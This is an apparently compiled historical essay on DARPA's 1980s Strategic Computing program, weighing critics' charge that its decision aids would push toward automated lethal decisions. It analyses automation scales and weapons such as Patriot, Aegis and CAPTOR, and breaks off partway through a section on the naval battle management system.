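# Did the military decision aids of the 1980s push toward automated lethal decisions?

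## The Strategic Computing program and the charge against it

Strategic Computing was an American research program that aimed to build machines able to see, understand speech and reason, and to demonstrate their use in war. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds university and company research for the US Department of Defense, planned the program and ran it from 1983 to 1993. DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The last two were decision aids, meaning systems that sort information, predict outcomes or recommend actions to a person who then decides. A group of computer scientists objected that machines like these would end up making the decision to kill, however they were officially described, but the program's defenders denied this.

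The objectors came from a field that had grown with DARPA's funding. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of pieces from 1985 to 1987, one objector, Jacky, credits the agency with a central part in launching American computer science and describes the strain that followed when this sponsor of general research turned openly to weapons.

### Where the program came from

Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper shaped the plan with different aims. Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance a whole field at once. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the program, he pictured a pyramid with shared tools and services at the bottom, followed by microchips, new computer designs, artificial intelligence software, and machine intelligence at the top. Cooper, the agency's director, wanted products that generals and members of Congress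 could easily imagine, because he doubted they would pay for such a broad effort.

In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993), Cooper later explained that Congress had refused two years in a row to raise DARPA's budget for basic research. So he decided on a large, visible program aimed at military problems, from which the agency could quietly pass some of the money to basic research. He recalled that university researchers disliked having fixed objectives but took the money.

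Some of the plan's military promise was packaging, so a critic who treats every sentence as a statement of intent will read too much into it. But it wasn't all packaging. Cooper also told Norberg that he and his superior, Richard DeLauer, had agreed to try to get artificial intelligence into the F-22 fighter, then at the planning stage, because they feared its single pilot would have more to watch at supersonic speed than one person could manage. Cooper judged the applied side of the program by whether its ideas got into military systems.

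The argument that worked best with Congress was competition from Japan, which had announced its "Fifth Generation" program in artificial intelligence in 1981. Roland and Shiman report that Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought its researchers were well behind the Americans, but that Cooper still used the Japanese threat in private talks with legislators. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the bill that funded Strategic Computing.

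### What DARPA proposed

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983. The agency estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, but set no figures for the later years. Only $6 million of the first year's budget and $27 million of the third's was for military systems. Nearly all the rest was for chips, computer designs, software and shared facilities. At this stage, the military systems were meant to "pull" the technology along by setting levels of performance that engineers working on the underlying technology had to reach. DARPA expected spending on these systems to rise quickly towards the end of the decade. By Roland and Shiman's count, the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over the ten years, and it never achieved the machine intelligence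 it had promised.

DARPA explained why the services needed such machines with an example from a recent conflict, in which one side had a computer-controlled radar that could find and follow aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and knew how it behaved. Four of its aircraft came over the horizon in a tight group and then split off in four directions, and the radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test the new code, and have it flown out, which took several days.

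DARPA drew the general lesson that faster weapons were pushing armed forces to rely on computers, but that battles were becoming harder to predict and computers with fixed logic cope badly with surprises. Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee the same thing early in 1984, according to a trade-press report that Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied to an online discussion group.

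The agency placed much of its hope in the expert system, a program that reasons from a large set of if-then rules taken from human specialists. A rule for monitoring an aircraft might be "if the hydraulic pressure is falling and the pump is working, then suspect a leak." When the facts the program has at that moment match the "if" part of a rule, the rule "fires" and produces a conclusion or an action. A new conclusion can trigger further rules. DARPA saw two advantages over ordinary software. An expert system can show its user the reasoning behind a conclusion, and people can change its rules quickly when circumstances change, which the radar crews had been unable to do.

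The program depended on expert systems much larger and faster than were typical at the time. The average system had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the self-driving vehicle would need about 6,500 rules firing at 7,000 a second, at least seventy times the existing speed, and that the naval system would need about 20,000 rules.

The Army's autonomous land vehicle was meant to drive itself up to 50 kilometres cross-country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, planning its route from map data and correcting it from camera images. In DARPA's example mission, it would then identify and report targets in the area it had reached, but the agency also listed weapons delivery among the missions such vehicles could support.

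The pilot's associate, for the Air Force, was to be a group of expert systems in the cockpit that would take spoken commands, handle routine chores and spot the early signs of a malfunction. It would also store knowledge of tactics and enemy forces, and each pilot would train his own associate to respond as he preferred.

The Navy's battle management system was to display the situation around an aircraft carrier and its escorts, rank the enemy's possible intentions by likelihood, propose courses of action and simulate the outcome of each. After the commander chose one, the system would write the operation plan, send it to those concerned and compare events with the simulation.

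### Why people confused it with Star Wars

Strategic Computing was separate from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though many people thought it was part of that program. SDI, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was a missile defense program that followed a speech by President Reagan in March 1983. Its managers were looking for ways to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. SDI had its own organization within the Department of Defense and, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), cost $22 billion over eight years. Strategic Computing stayed with DARPA, cost less than a twentieth as much, and aimed at machine intelligence in general, with uses on ordinary battlefields.

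Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had similar names, and both began in 1983. Roland and Shiman point out that part of SDI's early work was also done inside DARPA, and some observers suspected that Strategic Computing, the smaller program, was being used to hide SDI's costs. A more substantial reason to connect the two was that DARPA was promising a new kind of computer when computing had become one of the disputed parts of SDI. A layered missile defense would need an enormous computer program to run it, and critics argued that nobody knew how to write one that size without errors.

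DARPA had encouraged the connection in its own plan, which listed missile defense among the possible uses of the technology behind the naval system. The plan also cited it as the extreme case, in which events would move so fast that people would have to rely almost completely on automation. Cooper did not believe SDI would work. He moved as much of DARPA's missile defense research as he could into the new organization and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "got rid of" it.

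Even if a space-based laser would have to fire before anyone could reach the president, that is a fact about SDI. The claim that a pilot or an admiral would be equally short of time needs its own evidence.

### The assessment of 1985

The best-known attack on the program came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). CPSR started in October 1981 at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, as an electronic discussion group about nuclear war. It became a formal organization in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's speech. Its members disagreed early on about whether to argue that military use of computers was wrong or that it would not work. Finn and DuPont found in the group's papers that Brian Smith, the first president, strongly favored technical arguments about the limits of computers.

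Smith's preference shows in "The 'Strategic Computing Plan': An Assessment", which he wrote with Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman. Ornstein had worked on the computerized air defense network of the 1950s, so he knew military systems firsthand. The three published a version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, then the assessment itself in the *Communications of the ACM*, a journal of the computing profession, in February 1985. The magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it in full that spring.

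Ornstein, Smith and Suchman worry about growing reliance on automated decision making in critical military situations. They say at the start that they do not object to the underlying technology or to military projects as such, and they accept that artificial intelligence is powerful and important. Their concern is much narrower than the talk of "killer robots" that Roland and Shiman found elsewhere in CPSR's campaign.

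Their argument starts from three trends in modern war. Weapons are becoming more powerful, so a mistake does more damage. Planning is becoming more separated from execution in time and distance, so commanders depend on large, indirect systems to carry out their intentions. The pace of war also keeps rising, so a miscalculation can have huge effects before anyone can contain it. Together, these trends had left two countries able to destroy each other in less than an hour.

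DARPA's planners had also noticed the speed and complexity. As Ornstein, Smith and Suchman restate the planners' reasoning, fast battles force us to use computers, but existing computers can't handle surprises. We then fall back on people, who can't cope without computers either, so we need better computers. The three reject that conclusion. If a situation is too fast and too strange for both people and machines, reliable decisions may be impossible, and the planners are hoping for reliability "where there may simply be no way to achieve it". In the three critics' view, a cleverer machine gives policymakers and the public a false sense of security.

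They cite the American missile warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise had caused one and a flock of geese another. A failing chip had put stray numbers into a message reporting the number of incoming missiles, and an operator had once loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive. Each time, the main protection was a person who had common sense and enough time to use it.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argue that an expert system could not supply the common sense. Their example is giving a friend directions to your house. You don't explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tire, because you rely on the friend's general experience of the world, and neither of you could list beforehand which parts of it will matter. A rule-based machine's rules have to be written beforehand, so it is liable to behave oddly just when something unforeseen happens. DARPA itself had called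 the unforeseen the great problem of modern war.

The assessment argues the danger better than it describes DARPA's plan. It quotes DARPA as predicting that leaders will "be forced to rely solely on their people" when events are unpredictable. DARPA wrote that this will often happen and that leaders will go on using computers for routine tasks, but the assessment leaves out both qualifications. It also treats the missile defense passage as proof that DARPA meant to hand strategic weapons to automatic systems, although DARPA had mentioned missile defense as an example of what worried commanders. The April 1984 Senate hearing that the assessment quotes at length was about SDI. These problems don't weaken the argument about common sense, but they leave open how large a role DARPA had actually proposed for machines.

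Computer scientists were divided over the program. In *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in the same journal in July 1985, Mark Stefik assessed it as ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound". Some people who had no quarrel with the Pentagon also had doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of a defense research corporation, sat on a panel that advised the Department of Defense on the program. According to Roland and Shiman, both thought artificial intelligence was less mature than DARPA supposed, and Brooks complained that the plan favored glamorous work over feasible work.

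The critics' doubts about the machines both supported and weakened their warning. Unreliable machines would be dangerous if used, but machines that never worked would take over no decisions. The critics could be right about the danger only if the machines worked well enough for the services to buy them but were still too unreliable to trust.

### The charge, premise by premise

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argue that DARPA was giving machines a part in critical decisions, that war was getting too fast for people, and that nobody can write common sense down as rules. These claims are not enough to show that a decision aid makes the decisions, because a commander can ignore its bad advice. A critic must also claim that the people who use the aid will tend to go along with it and that their consent will become a formality. Members of CPSR also worried that a vehicle built for reconnaissance might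 soon become a robot tank. The full charge therefore has six premises.

1. The plans of the 1980s gave machines a part in lethal decisions, that is, in choices to apply deadly force to a particular target or class of targets.
2. Faster war leaves people too little time to make those decisions themselves.
3. The judgment that such decisions require cannot be written as rules.
4. People defer to the advice of machines instead of checking it.
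5. Human approval therefore becomes nominal: a person must still consent, but lacks the time, the information or the authority to refuse.
6. Building decision aids leads on to building automated weapons.

The charge does not require all six claims to be true. Either lack of time or deference to machines could alone make a person's approval meaningless. The claim about judgment and rules concerns how bad the results would be if the machine decided, not who would end up deciding. Decision aids might also lead to automated weapons even if every aid of the 1980s left its user fully in charge.

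Cooper answered, in testimony that Newman relayed, that the computers would predict the results of proposed actions and manage the flood of information, leaving commanders free "to focus on the larger strategic issues".

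## What counts as an automated lethal decision

An attack results from several smaller choices, and a machine can make some of them while people make the others. Cooper's answer to the critics treated the commander's decision as a single choice, separate from the computer's help with it. The critics also spoke of "the decision" as a single choice, one that a machine might take over whole. So it matters which of the smaller choices each side had in mind.

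### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft. The crew and their machines first detect it, which means telling a real object from noise and following it long enough to learn its course. Then they identify it as an enemy bomber, an airliner or one of their own planes. If several hostile aircraft are coming, they must select which one to shoot at and with what. Someone then authorizes the attack under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom forces may use their weapons. The ship fires, and for a short while it may still be possible to abort the attack, for instance if the aircraft turns out to be friendly.

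The military calls this sequence the "kill chain". In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how American engineers automated it piece by piece. In his account, machines came to track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon in its final approach.

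A machine can do any of these jobs while people do the rest. A computer can track a hundred aircraft while a person identifies them, or a torpedo can steer itself towards a ship that a captain has chosen. A weapon can also abort on its own by ending its search after a set time.

Authorization differs from the other parts of a lethal decision because it still comes from a commander, even when a computer checks whether the commander's conditions have been met. When a machine is said to fire "on its own authority", somebody gave it permission earlier.

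### Scales of automation

The best-known way of grading the division of labor between people and computers came from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface control unmanned craft that search the seabed, recover objects and handle things with mechanical arms. The operator of such a craft doesn't have to guide every movement. He can give an order, let the computer carry out a stretch of the work, and then look in again. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, which run roughly as follows in the version now in common use:

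1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if he asks.
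9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

For weapons, the big change comes between levels 5 and 6, when the system stops needing the operator's approval to attack and instead attacks unless the operator stops it. At level 6, an attack therefore goes ahead even if the operator is too confused or distracted to respond, or is dead.

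A single number can hide differences between the stages of a task, though. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing most tasks into four stages and grading each one separately. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list the stages in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* as acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out.

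A computer that offers an admiral three plans and leaves him to choose is only at level 3. But if it has also merged the radar reports, labeled some contacts as hostile and estimated what they intend to do, the analysis may be almost entirely automatic. The admiral is then free to choose, but he relies on an assessment that nobody aboard has checked.

Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results on two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave military users detailed information about every missile and mission, with some simple filtering, which the researchers classed as level 2 automation. The other, which they classed as level 3, used a search program to narrow the choices and showed them graphically. Users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but they also felt that the graphical one, even at level 3, left out too much for them to understand the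 problem completely.

Engineers in the 1980s already treated automation as a matter of degree. *Automation in the Cockpit* (1984) set out a matrix that assigned some tasks to the pilot alone, some to the computer alone and some to both. It recommended that both contribute to the mission's goals. The distinction between stages also helps to separate two kinds of military computing that people often confused. *Computing, research, and war* discusses "smart weapons", which destroy targets with minimal human intervention, separately from battle management systems, which coordinate people and resources. A smart weapon mostly automates the end of the kill chain, while a battle management system automates the analysis that comes before it.

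The critics also had a scale, which Roth set out in the CPSR newsletter in the fall of 1987. A student web page, *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, summarizes it. The scale starts with direct operator control, in which a person is in physical contact with the weapon. Under teleoperator control, the person works it from a distance, as with a remotely piloted aircraft. Under preprogrammed operation, the machine follows fixed orders on its own. Under structured control, it has sensors or artificial vision and can react to its surroundings in basic ways. The next level is full autonomy.

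Roth's scale mixes how far the operator is from the weapon with how much the machine decides. Moving a pilot from the cockpit to a control room a hundred miles away doesn't give the machine any more decisions to make. A preprogrammed missile flying to fixed coordinates has no operator after launch, but a person chose exactly what it would hit.

Jacky sorted weapons by a simpler test in a message in Neumann's *RISKS DIGEST 4.64* (1987), an online bulletin about the dangers of computer systems. With a precision-guided weapon, the soldier selects the target and guides the weapon all the way to it. With a "fire and forget" weapon, the soldier selects the target and the weapon guides itself. With an autonomous weapon, the weapon selects the target. Jacky complained that a magazine's cover story on smart weapons had blurred these categories, and that it was unclear which of the weapons existed.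 The magazine described one bomb, still under development, that would fly a planned route until it detected something matching a stick-figure picture of a target such as a railroad bridge.

Jacky's question of who selects the target gives a workable definition. A lethal decision is automated when a machine's output determines that a particular target will be attacked, and no person has chosen that target or the specific group it belongs to, such as a column of tanks that a pilot has seen. The machine doesn't have to be clever or understand what it is doing.

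### In the loop, on the loop and in advance

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete the action until a person acts (level 5 on the ten-level scale). A human is on the loop when the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it (level 6). A human is out of the loop when the machine can complete the action and nobody can stop it.

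Engineers at the time used the first of these phrases casually. *Modern Techniques for the Control of RPV's* (1987), a paper on the remotely piloted aircraft that gunners use for target practice, describes a range from maximum human intervention to "a complete elimination of the man-in-the-loop". It adds that the human was generally becoming a supervisor.

All three phrases describe what a person can do once a target has appeared. Delegation in advance happens earlier, when a person chooses the conditions under which a machine will act without further approval. That person can still supervise the machine. For example, a captain who switches on an automatic defense has delegated in advance, but he is still on the loop if he can switch it off in time.

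An automated lethal decision needs very little machinery, as a land mine shows. A soldier chooses where to bury the mine and what pressure will set it off. After that, detection, "identification", selection and firing all happen in a single mechanical movement. The person who steps on the mine may be an enemy soldier or a farmer, and nobody chose that person. This counts as an automated lethal decision, strange as that may seem for a pressure plate, because the dispute is about who picks the victim and not about how sophisticated the device is.

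A homing torpedo is classified differently, although it is a much more capable machine. The American Mk-24 "Fido", dropped from aircraft, first saw combat in May 1943. It used underwater microphones around its body to locate and follow German submarines. If an aircrew has found a submarine and drops a torpedo on it, the crew has selected the target and the torpedo only chases it. For this reason, Work classes it as a weapon that homes in on a target chosen by a person. The classification depends on the target being the only thing nearby that the torpedo could follow. If the torpedo followed some other vessel instead, the machine would have selected the target.

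The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defense against incoming missiles and planes. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* says that it can fire autonomously when the ship is under attack but cannot search for enemies, and that operators are always present to take over. Because of these limits, the association does not count Phalanx as a full autonomous weapon, but Work calls air defenses with an automatic mode "autonomous" and adds that humans supervise them. The definition used here does not require a weapon to search for targets. When Phalanx fires by itself at an incoming missile, no person has selected that missile, so the decision is automated, with a person on the loop. The case is also fairly easy morally, since the gun's intended target is usually a machine and not firing may mean losing the ship.

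Whether the Army's Patriot air defense system makes automated lethal decisions depends on the mode its crew selects. The radar, missiles and crew are the same in both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator can only veto a launch and has about 15 seconds to do so, according to Cummings and colleagues. They also say that crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and they suspect that this mode was involved in the shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003.

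The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode. Work explains that such modes are for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that both Aegis and Patriot can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander who turns on the automatic mode makes a real decision about a situation he can see, but he does not decide separately on each object the system then attacks.

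### What machines already did before 1983

These cases matter for the timing in the charge against DARPA. By October 1983 the armed forces had already been automating air defense for a quarter of a century, so if Strategic Computing pushed them towards automated lethal decisions, it pushed them from that starting point.

Work traces the effort to the Japanese suicide attacks on American ships off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the fear of atomic bombers reaching the United States. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, began directing the continent's air defense in the late 1950s. It turned reports from radars around the edge of the country into tracks without human help. It then showed operators which defenses were in range and could intercept each target, and the operators gave the order to engage. Later versions could send updated information to the firing units without a person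 in between.

In terms of the four stages, SAGE had automated most of the information gathering and much of the analysis, and it offered a short list of options for the decision. People still gave the order. In 1956 the Navy started work on a smaller counterpart, the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), to control the air defense of groups of ships. So computerized decision aids were already an old idea when DARPA proposed one for a carrier group.

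Some weapons had gone further. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine that held a torpedo and was anchored in deep water. Once someone had placed and activated it, it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. No person had to approve the attack or even know about it. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and the first Aegis cruiser in January 1983, nine months before DARPA published its plan.

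Some lethal decisions were already automated before DARPA's Strategic Computing program, so critics who assume that people had made them all will exaggerate DARPA's influence. But the earlier machines worked on narrow problems. SAGE calculated positions, speeds and ranges, and CAPTOR recognized a type of sound. DARPA wanted its naval system to judge what the enemy intended. Any push from Strategic Computing would have been toward automating the interpretation of confused situations, which the older systems had largely left to people.

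Work's history also suggests that the services automated the final steps for practical reasons that had little to do with artificial intelligence. Nobody can watch over a mine on the ocean floor for months, and a crew can't keep up with dozens of missiles at once. Work is sympathetic to these weapons and describes the military as cautious throughout, so his judgment that they have been safe deserves some suspicion, but the basic chronology doesn't depend on that judgment.

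### Are autonomous weapons just booby traps?

If people have long delegated killing to devices, perhaps the idea of a machine's decision is confused. Phil Lemmons, the editor of the computer magazine *Byte*, took this view in January 1985. His *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility* (Lemmons, 1985) was partly a reaction to the previous fall's presidential debates, in which one candidate had warned that the other's programs might irrevocably delegate decisions about the fate of the earth to computers. Lemmons thought the candidate was either ignorant of computers or a demagogue.

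Lemmons argued that autonomous weapons are only "glorified booby traps", and that whoever deploys them must answer for everything they do. Computers follow instructions, he said, and people write the instructions, build the weapons and choose where to use them. In his view, a hidden pit of sharpened stakes is just as autonomous as an unmanned tank, and nobody doubts that the man who dug the pit is responsible for the death of whoever falls in, even if he meant to catch someone else. Lemmons feared that the phrase "autonomous weapons" would let generals blame the computer. He gave the example of a school's new computer that had been blamed for scheduling some pupils' lunch at 8:30 in the morning, when somebody had forgotten to tell it that lunch comes in the middle of the day.

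As an argument about blame, this is hard to fault. A computer can't stand trial, and a leader couldn't excuse a missing continent by saying "the autonomous weapon was in a loop", as Lemmons imagined one doing. But the argument doesn't settle how to divide the blame. One man plans, digs and hides the pit, whereas a modern weapon involves an engineer who describes the targets in software, an official who approves the design and an officer who switches it on, perhaps years later. *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons* reports the view of Beusmans and colleagues that responsibility rests with the commander who orders the weapon's use and the operator who decides to use it, but also with the designers who build in the knowledge of what a target is. That is fair, though with so many people involved, each can blame someone else.

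But Lemmons also concluded that "People decide", and this doesn't follow. A man who digs a pit for soldiers and kills a child is responsible for the death because he risked other people's lives, but he never decided to kill a child. Similarly, a person who deploys a weapon can be fully responsible for the deaths it causes without having selected its victims.

A defender of Lemmons could reply that soldiers seldom know whom they are killing. A gunner who shells a hillside doesn't know who is in each trench, and nobody says that the shell made the decision. That's true, so a decision delegated in advance can still be a human one even if the human can't name each target. But the gunner knows roughly what is on the hillside at that moment. The test is whether the person who sets the conditions can foresee what kinds of things will meet them.

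CAPTOR does well on this test. Its designers wanted it to attack Soviet submarines, but they could only give it a pattern of sound to listen for, and an error was possible wherever the two didn't match. But as Work points out, there were no civilian objects deep under the sea, and friendly submarines would know where the mines lay and keep away, so the condition for attack nearly matched the designers' intention. An officer who activated the minefield could fairly say that he had decided to sink the submarines that entered it.

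The Navy fielded the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the early 1980s. A crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it switched on its radar and searched the area that the ship could have reached since the launch. That area grows with the square of the time. A ship that can do 30 knots could be anywhere within 7.5 nautical miles after 15 minutes, a circle of about 180 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes the circle covers about 700. If other ships are scattered evenly over the sea, it now contains four times as many of them. The crew chose one ship, but the longer the search lasts, the less their choice determines which ship the missile finds. The Pentagon later gave up a small searching missile called LOCAAS because, according to Work, its leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing rose with the area and length of the search.

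The comparison with a pit also fails here, because a pit stays where it was dug and its digger can at least see who uses the path. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, distinguishes autonomous weapons from their forerunners by their ability to work unsupervised in open, changing surroundings, against a variety of targets and over long periods. Sauer admits that the contrast is somewhat artificial, because autonomy comes in degrees. The degrees matter here because each of these features makes it harder to know in advance what the weapon will attack.

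Lemmons partly conceded this point, writing that the hard part is for people to foresee all circumstances and write instructions that handle them well. Where they can't, they decide only to accept a risk, and the machine's actions determine who bears it. Delegating to a soldier is different in this respect, because a soldier told to shoot anyone who crosses a line can still see that the person crossing it is a child and hold fire.

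Strategic Computing made a machine's actions harder to foresee in another way. Someone who sets a tripwire knows the one condition that will set it off, but DARPA planned its naval system around thousands of rules that could trigger one another. If a machine like that ever controlled weapons directly, the commander who switched it on would be delegating the decision to fire under rules he could not have read through, and he would be even less able to predict how they would interact.

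## What the Pentagon's plans said about the human's place

DARPA never said outright whether its machines would choose targets or fire weapons. Its plan supports both readings, sometimes on the same page. On the first page, DARPA suggests that the United States "might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions. Two paragraphs later, it predicts that such machines will leave people with more attention to define objectives and "render judgments on the compelling aspects of the moment".

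Both sentences could be true. Someone who sends an unmanned aircraft to bomb a particular bridge has defined an objective and made a judgment. The sentences conflict only if the aircraft also decides what to attack, and DARPA didn't say that it would. So the truth of the charge's first premise, that the plans gave machines a part in lethal decisions, depends on the details of each application.

A second document, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), fills in some of those details. In January 1983, nine months before DARPA published its plan, Cooper's superior Richard DeLauer had asked the Pentagon's outside advisers to list military uses for the coming computers. Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, chaired the panel, which included Brooks and Everett. The members disagreed so much that they put their most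 detailed proposals in signed appendices, each with a warning that it might not reflect the group's views. An appendix therefore shows what a well-placed adviser thought reasonable to propose, not what the Pentagon had adopted as policy.

### What "autonomous" and "in the loop" meant

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *R&D Works Up the Options* (1983), Bernard Kulp, the chief scientist of Air Force Systems Command, described an "autonomous airplane" with a pilot in the cockpit. Kulp meant that the aircraft would no longer depend on ground stations or other aircraft for tasks such as threat analysis. Its computer would give the pilot a choice of actions and the associated probabilities. He insisted this was not robotics, and he thought it would be a very long time before an unmanned system could consistently beat a man.

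The same article lists "autonomous guided weapons" among the Air Force's research projects. These were missiles that would lock on to a target after launch without any data link. "Autonomous" again means free of outside links, but here the missing link is between the weapon and the person who fired it.

The term "man in the loop" was just as loose, because a person can have a place in several loops, including steering. Engineers writing about target drones in 1987 discussed eliminating the man in the loop, but they meant that nobody would have to fly the drone by radio, not that a machine would decide to kill.

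Another loop is the release of a weapon. A person launches the lock-on-after-launch missile of 1983, but nobody confirms the target it locks on to in flight. Policy is a much slower loop, in which people write the rules of engagement and decide when to switch a weapon on. A general who does this is in the policy loop, though he may not be supervising the weapon when it fires.

Steering a vehicle and releasing its weapons are different jobs, but they can depend on the same radio link. In a March 1984 letter that the Defense Science Board printed with its report, Everett pointed out that remotely piloted vehicles needed a reliable, high-capacity link that an enemy couldn't jam. A more intelligent vehicle would need the link less. This is a good engineering reason to stop steering by radio, but an operator who no longer sees what the vehicle sees can't approve its target. Automating the steering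 can therefore take the person out of the lethal decision even if nobody proposed doing so. Designers could avoid this by deliberately keeping enough of the link to send one picture and a yes or no, which may be all that approving a target requires.

### Vehicles that might attack

Under DARPA's definition, an autonomous vehicle accepts "high-level goal statements". One set of goals specifies its destination and the routes to avoid, and another specifies its mission. The reconnaissance vehicle in DARPA's example is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, because it acts without asking and then informs people. But steering around a tree and sending back a report are not lethal decisions.

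The "weapons delivery" mission, which DARPA didn't explain, is harder to classify. A high-level goal statement could be "destroy the bridge at this map reference" or "destroy any tanks in this valley". In the first case, a person has chosen the target, and the vehicle is like a slow cruise missile. (DARPA counted some cruise missiles among the autonomous systems that already existed.) In the second, the vehicle chooses the targets, so the lethal decision is automated.

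DARPA had something like the second order in mind for at least some weapons. On the same page, it predicts that the program will help realize the potential of systems with "more adaptive, predatory forms of terminal homing". Terminal homing is the last part of a weapon's approach, when it steers itself onto a target. The word "predatory" suggests that the weapon would look for a target itself, rather than only follow one its crew had picked out.

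A vehicle that could hunt was then a distant prospect. According to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), the panel heard in June that a vehicle using the best existing computers would navigate at about one mile an hour. The task described to the panel was surveillance.

Three contributors to the Defense Science Board report nevertheless went much further than DARPA had. In an appendix, Charles Herzfeld, Corwin Osborn and James Rosa proposed an unmanned aircraft that would loiter over the battlefield and attack valuable targets independently, using munitions against people, equipment and armor. They also imagined land vehicles that would search out and destroy the enemy. Their description of the aircraft includes no step at which a person approves a target, so it belongs at level 7 or above and would make automated lethal decisions.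 They wanted it mainly to keep crews and expensive aircraft away from enemy fire. They thought demonstration vehicles could be ready by the early 1990s if the services pushed for them.

The Pentagon advisers were more cautious about what to build first. They considered two ideas closest to a demonstration, a land vehicle for reconnaissance and an undersea vehicle for laying mines. They described reconnaissance as a "prelude" to harder jobs such as attacking targets. CPSR's worry that a scouting vehicle might become a robot tank therefore matched a sequence the advisers had written down.

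The minelayer would travel hundreds or thousands of nautical miles and place several dozen mines, working alone for a week or more. Presumably a commander would choose the waters and the vehicle's artificial intelligence would navigate there. The mines would then determine which ships were sunk, as mines had always done, so the lethal decision would rest with a much older kind of device than the artificial intelligence.

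The panel as a whole did not endorse the attack vehicles. It recorded "substantial debate" about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat and recommended a separate study of each type.

### What a pilot could arrange beforehand

DARPA proposed the pilot's associate because pilots had to base "life or death decisions" on more information than they could absorb. It described the machine as "not replacing but complementing the pilot", who would be free to concentrate on tactics and strategy. But even in its simplest form, the associate would start actions on its own "when prearranged".

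DARPA's example of that phrase is mild, though the phrase sounds alarming in a fighter aircraft. A pilot might tell the associate beforehand to adjust the controls to the sensitivity he prefers if the wing is damaged in combat. The pilot who delegates this task is also the person affected by the result. The associate is at about level 7 for a chore like this, and at level 3 or 4 when it offers tactical advice.

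DARPA set no limit on what a pilot could arrange in this way. He might want the associate to release decoy flares whenever a missile approached, which few people would object to. He might also want it to fire at the first aircraft that aimed a radar at him. DARPA neither proposed this nor ruled it out. The associate's stored information on tactics and the enemy would have given it much of what it needed to recommend a shot.

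DARPA planned for each pilot to train his own associate, but also for associates to exchange some newly learned knowledge automatically. An associate could then act on something its pilot had never taught it and perhaps didn't know it had learned.

In another appendix to the Defense Science Board report, the panel's aircraft specialists, retired Marine general Philip Shutler and William Shields, expected routine work to produce useful results first. They put maintenance management at the top of their list of early applications. They thought the hardest job would be combining data from many sensors, with some automated decision making, for low flight at night through hostile areas. They saw no sign of the necessary technology in existing expert systems and didn't expect it in time for aircraft whose designs would be settled in the 1980s.

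Everett thought that the associate should resemble a horse more than a second crew member. A trained horse handles the details of its own movement and needs only simple instructions, and in polo it can even be an active partner. A polo pony may follow the ball without being told to, but the rider still hits it. Kulp had admitted to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force had not yet worked out which tasks to leave to the human. Engineers could automate almost everything, he said, but "we just don't know yet what to automate".

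### Who prefers the "preferred option"?

The plan appears to come closest to automated lethal decisions in a sentence about the naval battle management system. DARPA writes that such a system must warn the decision maker of a problem, generate possible responses, evaluate them, "execute the preferred option" and monitor the results. Read on its own, this could mean that the machine carries out whichever option it has scored highest.

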